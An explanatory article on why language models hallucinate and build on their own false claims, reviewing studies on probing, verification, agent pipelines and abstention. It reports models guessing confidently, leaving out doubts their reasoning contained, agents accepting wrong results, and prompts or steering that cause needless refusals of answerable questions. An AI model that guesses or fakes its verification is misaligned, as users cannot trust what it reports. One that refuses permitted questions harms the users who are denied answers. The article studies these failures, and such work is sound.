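A wrong answer to a factual question can itself start a snowball, because the false statement is still in the context when the user asks the main question, even if the user noticed the mistake. It is safer to open a new session and state the correct fact in the first message. A cautious user could do this even when every answer is right, by asking the factual questions in one session and taking only the verified facts into another.

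A wrong reply also does not prove that the model never learned the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall in a direct answer. In its example, a model asked where the band Oasis played its first show might give the same wrong answer eight times out of eight without reasoning, but answer correctly after recalling details about the band's early days in Manchester. In either case, supplying the fact is more reliable than hoping the model will recall it.

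### How much a correct answer proves

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a user can learn from probes. Suppose the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the model knows the subject. A model that knows it answers any one probe correctly 95% of the time. A model that doesn't know it still gets 40% right, through guesswork and general knowledge. If the model passes three independent probes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it knows the subject:

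P(knows | three passes) = (0.5 × 0.95³) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 0.4³) ≈ 0.93

"Independent" here means that, among models with the same knowledge of the subject, passing one probe does not make passing another more likely. Three versions of the question about Hale's education would fail this condition, because a model that happened to know about Bowdoin would pass all of them. If the three probes test exactly the same thing, they count as one:

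P(knows | one pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.70

Passing easy questions is also weak evidence of real knowledge. If a model without that knowledge passed each probe 80% of the time, three independent passes would raise the probability that the model has it from 0.50 to only 0.63. A failure is stronger evidence. With the original numbers, two passes and one failure lower the probability from 0.50 to 0.32. The best probes therefore cover different facts and are hard enough that a model with only superficial knowledge would probably miss some.

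### Testing whether a model knows a subject

Luo, Xiao and Ma (2023), in *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models*, automated a check of this kind that runs before the model answers. Their method, *Self-Familiarity*, picks out the specialised names and terms in the user's question and asks the model to explain each one in a short paragraph. It then hides the term wherever it appears in the explanation and asks the model what the paragraph is about. The term's familiarity score is the probability the model assigns to an answer containing the original term. If a question contains several terms, the method averages their scores, giving rarer terms more weight. It blocks the answer if the result falls below a threshold.

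The researchers tested the method with 515 questions about 180 concepts from seven fields, including medicine, law and music. They invented 74 of the concepts, so no model could have learned about them. For the real concepts, GPT-4 compared each tested model's explanation with a reference to judge whether the concept was familiar to that model.

Self-Familiarity classified 85.0% to 88.2% of the questions correctly across four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Asking the models directly whether they recognised the terms was much less accurate, at 72.0% on the best model and 33.0% on the worst.

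These are old, small models, and recognising invented concepts may be easier than telling well-known subjects from half-known ones. The test also measured whether the method recognised unfamiliar concepts, not how many false statements it prevented. Still, the poor results for direct questions suggest that asking "Do you know about this drug?" is a poor way to test a model's knowledge.

A better first question asks for a specific fact. Luo and colleagues give the example of Skytrofa, a drug for children who are short because they produce too little growth hormone. GPT-3.5 described it as a treatment for a rare lung disease. A user who asked what Skytrofa treats and checked the answer against the drug's official label would have found the mistake before asking anything more complicated.

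In another example, the open model Vicuna-13B gave false information about Beyfortus, then a newly approved drug. Self-Familiarity flagged the name because the model could not produce it from its own explanation of the drug. When the researchers added information from a search engine, the model answered correctly. This is an example of supplying the facts after a failed probe.

Users can't run Self-Familiarity in an ordinary chat window because it needs the model's token probabilities and control over how the program searches for answers. They could imitate it by deleting the name from an explanation and asking in a fresh session what the text describes. But a model that has consistently learned something false could pass this test, so comparing the explanation with a reliable source is a better check.

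Later methods are also mainly for developers. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to judge, without further training, whether a model can answer a question. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a training method called *knowledge probing*, in which developers ask a model factual questions, replace its wrong answers with "I don't know" and train it on the result.

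*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) estimates the risk of hallucination from a model's internal state before the model writes anything. The method predicts a probability instead of a yes or no because the same model may answer a question correctly in one attempt and wrongly in the next. For the same reason, a user might repeat an important preliminary question in a second session.

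### Recognising a name without knowing much about it

Research on the internals of language models suggests why asking a model directly whether it is familiar with something works badly. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that respond to names that are familiar or unfamiliar to the model.

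Researchers asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and left out the rest. Some features inside the models were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, one feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

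The researchers then changed these features while the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model was answering. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and in one example it refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent details about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

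A known-name feature shows that the model can recall something about a person, but not which facts. By the study's definition, Hale could count as known if the model recalled his state and party, even if it could not recall where he studied. The model might then answer a question about his education instead of declining. This is an inference from the results, because the study excluded many such half-known names and did not test them directly. It suggests that probes should test the same kind of fact as the main question. If the main question depends on where people studied, a correct answer about which state they represented is weak evidence that the model can recall their education.

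### Giving the model an answer to check first

*Verification-first prompting* is another way to delay the model's own answer. The user suggests a possible answer, which can be random, and asks the model to check it before solving the problem. Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, suggested "1" for every maths problem and a random option for every multiple-choice question, and told the models that the suggestion might be wrong.

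They illustrate the idea with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. If a model first checks the suggestion that the ball costs $1, it has to work out that the bat would cost $2 and the two together $3. This makes it write down both conditions before it looks for the answer.

The table compares the method with step-by-step prompting for three of the eight models tested. GSM8K and MATH500 are sets of maths problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

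| Model | GSM8K: step by step | GSM8K: verify first | MATH500: step by step | MATH500: verify first | GPQA: step by step | GPQA: verify first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.0% | 87.2% | 59.8% | 65.6% | 30.8% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.9% | 95.8% | 75.6% | 78.8% | 42.4% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 88.6% | 45.6% | 52.6% | 27.1% | 30.3% |

Accuracy improved for every model on every question set it was tested on, but the gains were smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which depends more on knowledge. Wu and Yao acknowledge that checking a random answer cannot supply a fact the model lacks. They report that Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 94.9% on GPQA-Diamond with the method, which reduced its errors by about 30%, or roughly four mistakes on a set of only 198 questions.

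The models wrote 22% to 46% more text on average, which may account for some of the improvement. On the maths problems, the researchers also began the model's reply with "If the answer 1 is correct,". That opening prevents the model from committing to an answer at the start, but users of most chat products can't write the beginning of a reply.

Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that wrong drafts in the prompt made most models less accurate. The results probably differ because a bare "1" contains no reasoning for the model to copy. If a user wants to suggest an answer, it is probably safer to leave out any argument for it.

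The method can also introduce errors. Wu and Yao found a noticeable number of problems that models, especially smaller ones, solved with step-by-step prompting but got wrong when asked to verify a suggested answer first. In one, the correct answer was 7 dozen eggs, but the model rejected the suggested answer, counted the eggs three times over and got 21 dozen.

For the senator question, a user could suggest Hale in the prompt as a possible answer, say that this may be wrong, and ask the model to check everywhere he studied. This tests only one candidate, so if the model rejects Hale, it still has to check the other senators.

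### Facts that a model knows but does not use

A model can answer every simple factual question correctly and still get the main question wrong. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a short biography that fitted both scientists, then a fact that ruled one of them out, and the model had to identify the scientist described. In one example, the choices are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the text says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but a model may choose Einstein because it associates him so strongly with relativity.

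The researchers tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. In the setting they describe as most sensitive to recall, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. Many of the errors occurred even though the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices that require almost no specialised knowledge. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. In a similar example from their paper, many models recommend walking rather than driving to a car wash 50 metres away, although the car has to be there to be washed. Probes would probably not predict such mistakes, because a model that recommends walking surely knows what a car wash is for.

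Correct answers to separate questions show that a model can recall the facts, but not how it would use those answers if they were in its context. A model that has just written that Einstein formulated special relativity might be less likely to choose him when answering the main question. An experiment could test this by asking the main question alone, after relevant factual questions, and after the same number of unrelated questions. It would also need some senator questions whose correct answer is "Yes", to rule out a general tendency to answer "No".

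Probes also require the user to know what to ask. This is fairly easy for the senator questions, which name the two facts to check. It is harder for the number 9677, because nobody could predict that GPT-4 would claim 13 as a factor. Ruling out every possible factor would take 25 questions, one for each prime number up to 97. In the flight problems, the prompt already contains all the facts, so a probe could only test whether the model had read the list correctly. Probes are therefore most useful when the main question depends on a few facts that the user can identify and look up.

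## Checking claims in a fresh session and between agents

Users cannot ask beforehand about a false claim they do not expect, such as 13 being a factor of 9677. Once GPT-4 has made the claim, they can test it with a verification question, such as "Is 9677 divisible by 13?"

The question should be asked in a fresh session so that the earlier answer cannot influence the reply. It is also narrower than the general review prompts that often made answers worse in Huang and colleagues' tests.

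A fresh session does not help with facts the model learned wrongly. *GANDR* (2026) describes a system for legal questions in which one copy of a model drafts an answer and another copy, with a separate context, checks each claim. The separation hides the drafter's reasoning from the checker, but both copies have the same learned knowledge and may favor text like their own.

### How many wrong answers the check would miss

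The counts that Zhang and colleagues published show how well such a check could have worked in their experiment. Suppose a user had treated every rejected claim as a warning. The wrong answers without a warning would be the ones whose supporting claims the model accepted in the fresh session:

unflagged wrong answers = all wrong answers − wrong answers with a rejected supporting claim

| Model and question set (500 questions each) | Wrong answers | Supporting claim rejected | Left unflagged |
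|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, primes | 374 | 346 | 28 |
| GPT-4, flights | 442 | 417 | 25 |
| GPT-4, senators | 435 | 323 | 112 |
| GPT-3.5, primes | 339 | 125 | 214 |

Across all three sets, GPT-4 would have had 165 unflagged wrong answers out of 1,500 (11.0%) with the check, compared with 83.4% without it. The check would have helped GPT-3.5 much less on primes, because GPT-3.5 accepted most of its own false factors.

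These figures assume that the check never flags a correct answer, but the published tables do not measure how often it does. When GPT-4 correctly called a number prime, it gave no factors to check, and a correct "No" to a flight question contains no route to check. False alarms would occur on composite numbers and real routes, which the main experiment left out.

Suppose the test had also included 500 composite numbers and GPT-4 had given a true factor for each. If it then rejected 20% of those true factors, the user would get 100 false warnings alongside the 346 real ones. If it rejected 90%, the user would get 450 false warnings, and most warnings would be wrong.

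Longer arguments also give more chances for a false alarm. The researchers picked out the invalid flight by hand, but a user would have to ask about every flight on the route. If the model wrongly rejects a real flight 5% of the time, a route with four real flights has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

A warning also does not give the right answer. If 13 is not a factor of 9677, GPT-4's argument fails, but 9677 could still have other factors. Reversing every flagged answer would have worked in this experiment only because all the questions in a set had the same correct answer.

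### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, automated this kind of check. Their main tests used Llama 65B, an early open model from Meta, so the results are mostly of historical interest. The method has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes verification questions about the facts in the draft.
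3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer that takes the results into account.

In one example, a model asked for politicians born in New York City included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg in its list. When it answered separate questions about their birthplaces, it correctly gave Chicago and Boston. Its final list left both out.

The researchers compared several versions of the third step. In the *joint* version, the model writes and answers the questions in one pass with the draft still in its context, so it can repeat the draft's mistakes. In the *two-step* version, the model answers all the questions in a new prompt that does not contain the draft. The *factored* version gives each question its own prompt, so the answers cannot influence each other either. *Factor+revise* adds a separate prompt for each question that asks whether the new answer conflicts with the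 draft.

The table shows the share of correct names in lists of people by profession and birthplace, the share of correct items in harder lists (such as Mexican animated horror films), and the share of claims in biographies that an automated checker found support for.

| Method | Birthplace lists | Harder lists | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft without checks | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
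| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not reported |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factor+revise | not reported | not reported | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft improved results on all three tasks. This is the most direct evidence here for checking a claim apart from the answer that contains it, although each list test had only about 55 questions. Asking each question in a separate prompt worked about as well as asking them all in one new prompt. In the biographies, explicitly comparing the new answers with the draft added 7.7 points, while moving from the joint to the factored version added 2.9.

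Much of the improvement came from deleting material. The two-step method cut the average number of wrong names in a birthplace list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of correct names relatively small, though it is more than a third. The trade-off was better for the biographies. Multiplying the average number of facts by the share that were supported suggests that factor+revise cut unsupported facts from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, and supported facts only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

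In the study's best-known comparison, only about 17% of the names in the original lists were correct, while the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. Although this gap resembles snowballing, it would probably exist even if the earlier names in a list had no effect on the later ones, because listing is the harder task. Listing politicians born in Boston requires a search through all the people the model has information about, whereas answering "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" requires one fact about one person.

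The wording of the questions also mattered. On the harder lists, the factored method reached 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. The researchers also saw that ChatGPT tended to agree with claims in yes/no questions, whether they were right or wrong. Verification questions should therefore be open, like the probes about Hale's education.

### From a warning to a correction

Later tests have been less encouraging. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B for facts such as the molecular formulas of drugs. Asking the models to criticise and revise their answers did not reduce errors on any type of claim. For formation energy, a measure of a compound's stability, the revisions corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification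 did not help either.

The likely reason is that the models had never learned some of the formulas, so asking about them separately could not produce the right answer. Their errors were concentrated on rare compounds, including recent drugs. When a program checked the models' formulas against a chemical database and supplied the right one after each mismatch, the error rate fell from 22% to 4%. Most of that improvement came from the two open models, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 already made few formula errors.

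Polat and colleagues give a formula for the error rate after checking and correction:

error rate afterwards = e × (1 − d × r) + (1 − e) × f × b

Here e is the share of claims that were wrong at the start, d is the share of wrong claims that the check flags, and r is the share of flagged wrong claims that the revision fixes. The second part of the formula covers the harm from false alarms, where f is the share of correct claims that the check flags and b is the share of those that the revision makes wrong. For the formulas, e was 22%, d was 82% and r was 97%, which predicts an error rate of about 4.5% if false alarms do no harm.

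Zhang and colleagues measured e and d but not the other three quantities. For GPT-4 on primes, the formula gives an error rate of 5.6% (the 28 wrong answers that GPT-4 didn't flag) only if every flagged error is corrected and no correct answer is made wrong. If no flagged error is corrected, the error rate stays at 74.8%.

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) measured all five in a small experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad maths problems, and a reviewer accepted or rejected each solution. Gemini revised each rejected solution once.

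| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 52% |
| The same Gemini model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52% |

The same-model reviewer caught the most errors but also rejected more than a third of the correct answers. Gemini fixed only nine of the 41 wrong answers it had to revise. It kept 15 of the 18 correct answers that the reviewer rejected and changed the other three to wrong answers. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, its final score would have been 43%, lower than with no review.

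GPT-OSS-20B was the only reviewer that gave a statistically significant improvement over no review. Its advantage over the same-model reviewer could be due to chance, and the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of long solutions. However, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also found that checking by a model from another family often helped more than self-checking, and that stronger models were less effective at checking their own solutions. Users with access to models from two developers therefore have some reason to check one model's answers with the other.

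Models that detect an error often replace it with another wrong answer. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested self-correction and debates between models, and found that 53% to 94% of the replacements for detected errors were wrong, depending on the model and task. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line and check their own results. On average, they detected 61% of wrong results and accepted 90% of correct ones. Because most results were wrong, only about half of the results they accepted were correct.

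### Does a fresh session help with a whole document?

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews in the original session with reviews in a fresh one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The main score was F1, which combines the share of planted errors a review found with the share of its reported problems that matched a planted error.

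Fresh-session reviews had an average F1 of 28.6%, against 27.1% for a single review in the original session, a difference that could easily be chance. They did clearly better than a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7%. An earlier version of the paper claimed a larger advantage, but Song withdrew that claim after finding that the records of one run could not be verified. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of a fresh session, because the fresh sessions reviewed in English and the original ones in Korean.

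This is consistent with the Chain-of-Verification results, because Song's reviewer still read every false statement in the document. A new session removes the earlier conversation, but the model still sees the claim unless it is given a separate question without it. For example, a fresh session reviewing Song's own draft found 15 errors but missed that seven of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. A later session that concentrated on the references caught this.

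### One false figure in a four-agent pipeline

Companies increasingly connect several agents in a *pipeline*, a sequence in which each agent works from the previous one's output. Each agent has its own context, but a false claim in that output is still part of the material it has to use. Singh and Pawar (2026) studied such a pipeline for financial analysis in *The Hallucination Snowball*, a paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

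The researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, and the analyst calculates changes and ratios from them. The writer turns the results into a report of 300 to 500 words. The reviewer then checks whether the report is consistent, but has no access to the filings.

Singh and Pawar illustrate the problem with Boeing's cost of goods sold, which was $63.1 billion. Suppose the researcher reports $71.2 billion instead. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase over the previous year. The writer then describes "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer approves the report because its numbers and explanation are consistent with each other.

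An increase of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies a previous figure of about $65.7 billion. The true cost would have been about 4% lower than that, so the report explains an increase that never happened. A reader could discover this by looking up the original figure, but not by checking the report's logic.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the researcher's output for 140 questions. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. (The Boeing example illustrates the process, but its 12.8% error is below this range.) They tested two ways of detecting the errors after each stage. GPT-4o, given no sources, looked for suspicious claims, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values.

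| Text after this stage | Errors GPT-4o detected | Errors the program detected |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Singh and Pawar attribute the decline to facts becoming harder to check as they turn into calculations and then into prose. This is plausible, but some errors may have disappeared because the writer left out the figures containing them, and a detector cannot find an error that is no longer in the text. In a later run with a different model and no checks, 39.3% of the planted errors were absent from the final reports. The paper does not give detection rates for only the errors that remained at each stage, or a false-alarm rate for GPT-4o.

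### Does the timing of a check matter most?

Singh and Pawar then ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash in three ways: with no checks, with a check of the final report, and with a check after each of the first three agents. All the checks were programs that compared numbers with reference values, allowing a difference of 2%.

| Checks | Planted errors that survived | Reports with no planted error | Quality score (1 to 5) |
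|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 of 346 (60.7%) | 26 of 140 | 4.16 |
| At the end | 202 of 346 (58.4%) | 28 of 140 | 4.44 |
| At each handoff | 56 of 346 (16.2%) | 96 of 140 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar's experiment does not establish their conclusion that when a check takes place matters more than whether there is one, because the checks differed in more than timing. The checks at the handoffs passed corrections to the next agent, while the check at the end could only detect errors. Even a perfect check at the end could not have lowered the number of errors that survived, so the 2.3-point difference between using that check and using none must come from variation between runs.

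A fair comparison would let the end check send the report back for correction. Early checks might still do better, since the program in the first experiment detected 91.9% of errors after the first stage and 67.1% after the last. But even at 67.1% detection, an end check with corrections could likely have removed many of the errors, so the 42-point gap probably overstates the benefit of checking early.

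The paper's figures for individual checks also make late checks look weaker than they were. The check that followed the writer agent flagged 10.7% of the 346 planted errors, so Singh and Pawar give it an "escape probability" of 89.3%. But only 24.6% of the errors were still in the text by then. If the check flagged only errors that were still there, it caught about 43% of them. The same calculation gives about 78% for the check after the researcher and 74% for the check after the analyst.

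Singh and Pawar multiply the three escape probabilities to predict how many errors will survive:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

This calculation works only if each probability is measured on the errors that escaped the previous check, but the study measured all three on all 346 errors. 23.1% of the errors escaped all three checks, more than twice the predicted share. The checks used the same matching method, so an error that one check missed was likely to escape the others too. The later two checks raised the share of errors flagged at least once by only 1.5 percentage points.

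The first check may not be enough by itself, although Singh and Pawar recommend investing in it first. It flagged 75.4% of the errors, but 70.2% were still in the text after the analyst had received the corrections. The share fell to 24.6% after the next check and the writer's stage. Repeating the correction may therefore account for much of the reduction, as it did in Serval's counting test. The study did not test the first check on its own.

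The checks also had reference values for the planted errors, which is an unusual advantage. Someone who already has a reliable list of the right figures could give it to every agent. Smaller numerical errors might pass a check with a 2% tolerance, and number matching cannot catch an invented explanation such as "supply chain disruptions". The experiment shows that accurate corrections during the process can remove large numerical errors, but it does not show how well a language model would do as the checker.

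The quality score was 3.93 with checks at each handoff and 4.44 with the end check. Singh and Pawar attribute the lower score mainly to gaps in the reports. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the next agent removed the false number without adding the correct one. The score measured internal consistency, not whether the figures were true, so a fluent report based on a false figure could score well.

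It is uncertain how much handoff checks lower a report's score. Reports with handoff checks scored 0.23 points lower than those with no checks, but reports with the end check scored 0.28 points higher than those with no checks, even though the end check did not change any text. If chance can produce the 0.28-point difference, it could also produce the 0.23-point one.

*CLAIR-Fin* (2026) describes a system for answering financial questions that checks whether a draft follows from its evidence before passing it to a critical reviewer. The system audits the claims again at the end. If one attempt to repair a claim fails, the system marks it as having insufficient evidence.

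Agents also have to act on what a check finds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed agent runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The study also found faulty verification in 44 runs, which began with different kinds of mistakes, including fabricated facts and wrong decisions. An agent needs the source to check a fabricated fact but may need the user's original request to check a decision, so an early check can still fail if it relies on the wrong information.

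Someone using a chatbot to analyse a company's accounts can do this without building a pipeline. Before asking for growth rates, they can check the extracted figures against the accounts and correct any errors. They can then start a fresh session with the verified figures and the relevant pages of the accounts, and ask for the written summary there.

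## Telling the model to use only supplied data and to ask when unclear

A model given verified figures in a fresh session can still add its own. A *supplied-data instruction* tells the model to answer only from the material given and to say when that material is insufficient. Researchers call declining to answer for lack of knowledge or data *abstention*. Unlike a verification question, this instruction is meant to prevent the first false claim, so that the model has no false claim to build on.

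### One report, two prompts

Suppose a user pastes this short, invented report into a chat:

> In 2025 Harbour Ferries carried 412,000 passengers, up from 388,000 in 2024. Ticket revenue rose from £17.9 million to £18.6 million. A second route opened in May.

The user then asks how much profit the company made in 2025 and how fast it grew. The report gives no profit figure, and the growth question could refer to passenger numbers, which rose by 6.2%, or ticket revenue, which rose by 3.9%.

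With no further instructions, a model might reply that the company made £2.1 million. People who answer questions about profit usually start with a number, and the question implies that there is one. The model could then calculate a profit margin of 11.3% and credit the new route for it. It might also give one growth rate without mentioning the other. This hypothetical reply goes wrong in the same way as the Boeing report, where every later step was consistent with a false first figure.

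A prompt with a supplied-data instruction could look like this:

> Use only the report below. You may calculate from its figures. Before each answer, quote the sentence that supports it. If the report does not contain the information, write "Not in the report." If my question could mean more than one thing, ask me which I mean before answering that part.

A good reply would be that the profit is not in the report, followed by a question about whether growth means passengers or revenue.

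The instruction "Use only the report below" restricts where the model may get its facts. If the user asks for a profit figure that isn't in the report, this instruction alone gives the model no acceptable way to decline, so it has to either break the restriction or disappoint the user.

"Not in the report" is a true answer that the model can easily produce, and it leads naturally to the next topic, growth. If the model made up a profit of "£2.1 million" instead, it would naturally go on to explain that figure.

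Giving the model exact words to use when it doesn't know the answer may help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with the day and month if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The prompt specified a format for the date but didn't say how to reply if the model didn't know it. Three attempts are weak evidence, though, and a fuller instruction might also have failed.

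Asking for a quotation first means the model has to copy a sentence before it can state a figure, and the report has no sentence about profit to copy. When there is a suitable sentence, the quotation puts the source's words into the context just before the model answers. If the prompt asks for the quotation after the answer, the model has already committed to that answer and may quote anything that seems to support it, much as GPT-4 supplied factors after denying that 9677 was prime. Users can also check a quotation with a text search, which will show whether the sentence is in the document.

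A model told to ask about ambiguous requests doesn't commit to an interpretation until the user has supplied the missing information. Without that instruction, the model has to pick a meaning, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for people who write prompts for Claude, recommends giving Claude explicit permission to say that it doesn't know and telling it to use only the documents provided, not its general knowledge. For documents of more than 20,000 tokens, it recommends having Claude extract word-for-word quotes before starting the task. In a sample prompt about a privacy policy, Claude has to base its analysis only on the quotes it extracted, and write "No relevant quotes found" if there are none.

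In another of the guide's sample prompts, Claude writes a press release first, then looks for a quote to support each claim. It deletes any claim without one and leaves empty brackets so the user can see where something is missing. But Claude checks the claims with its own draft in the context, and Dhuliawala and colleagues found that verification worked better when the model could not see the draft.

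Anthropic says in its guide that giving Claude permission to admit uncertainty can "drastically reduce false information", but it gives no figures. The guide also doesn't suggest telling Claude to ask about ambiguous requests.

### Why models guess

A model should not need permission to say it doesn't know something. Kalai and three co-authors, who work at OpenAI or Georgia Tech, blame this need on the way developers test models.

 

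Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know" and a request for clarification. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues looked at how ten popular tests treat "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" might score below a fair answer containing hallucinations. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

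They propose stating a *confidence target*, t, in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when the expected score from answering is above zero. Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right, p, is higher than the target, t.

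With a confidence target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this target, but that would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.) A model that is 60% sure should abstain, because answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

| Chance of being right | Expected score under ordinary grading | Expected score with a target of 0.75 |
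|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The same calculation applies to the ferry company's growth. If the model assigns a 60% probability to the user meaning passengers, it should ask instead of choosing a meaning.

A user could put a confidence target in a prompt, but it would help only if the model's confidence were accurate. With a target of 75%, a model that is 95% confident in a false statement will still make that statement. Kalai and colleagues left open whether existing models would adjust their behaviour to a stated target.

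Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in May 2026. It again traces hallucinations to next-word prediction and to tests that reward unwarranted guessing. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

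*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that training can have this effect. The researchers tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. In one, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers counted any reply that avoided a definite answer as abstention, including a request for the missing detail.

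The tests included Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved in the earlier stages, except on questions with missing context, where it got worse. Abstention then fell after the last stage, in which reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check. This would be expected if rewarding correct answers encourages guessing, although the stage may have changed other things too.

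Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They often invented missing information, even in maths and science, which reasoning training focuses on. Letting one of them reason for longer made its answers to solvable problems more accurate, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell.

The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. In the experiment with primes, models similarly didn't use knowledge they had.

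Developers have since replaced all the models tested in *AbstentionBench*. The problem may remain, because Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than its predecessor.

### How much a cautious prompt helps

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a system prompt that described when a model should not give a definite answer. It made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without significantly lowering precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. They doubt that a prompt can fix the models' underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

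Needless refusals can increase even when precision stays the same. Suppose a test contains 100 questions that can't be answered and 100 that can. If a prompt raises correct abstentions from 40 to 80 and needless ones from 4 to 8, precision stays at 91%, but the model refuses twice as many answerable questions.

The largest measured effects come from medicine. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, *Communications Medicine*, 2025) describes 300 simulated patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. After doctors had checked the cases, the researchers gave them to six models and counted a reply as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

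A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average rate across six models from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found for other temperatures.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5. The model accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o had, but a single cautionary prompt reduced this to 7.67%. The result is from a preprint, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, but it shows that a newer model can be worse than an older one by default and still respond much better to an instruction.

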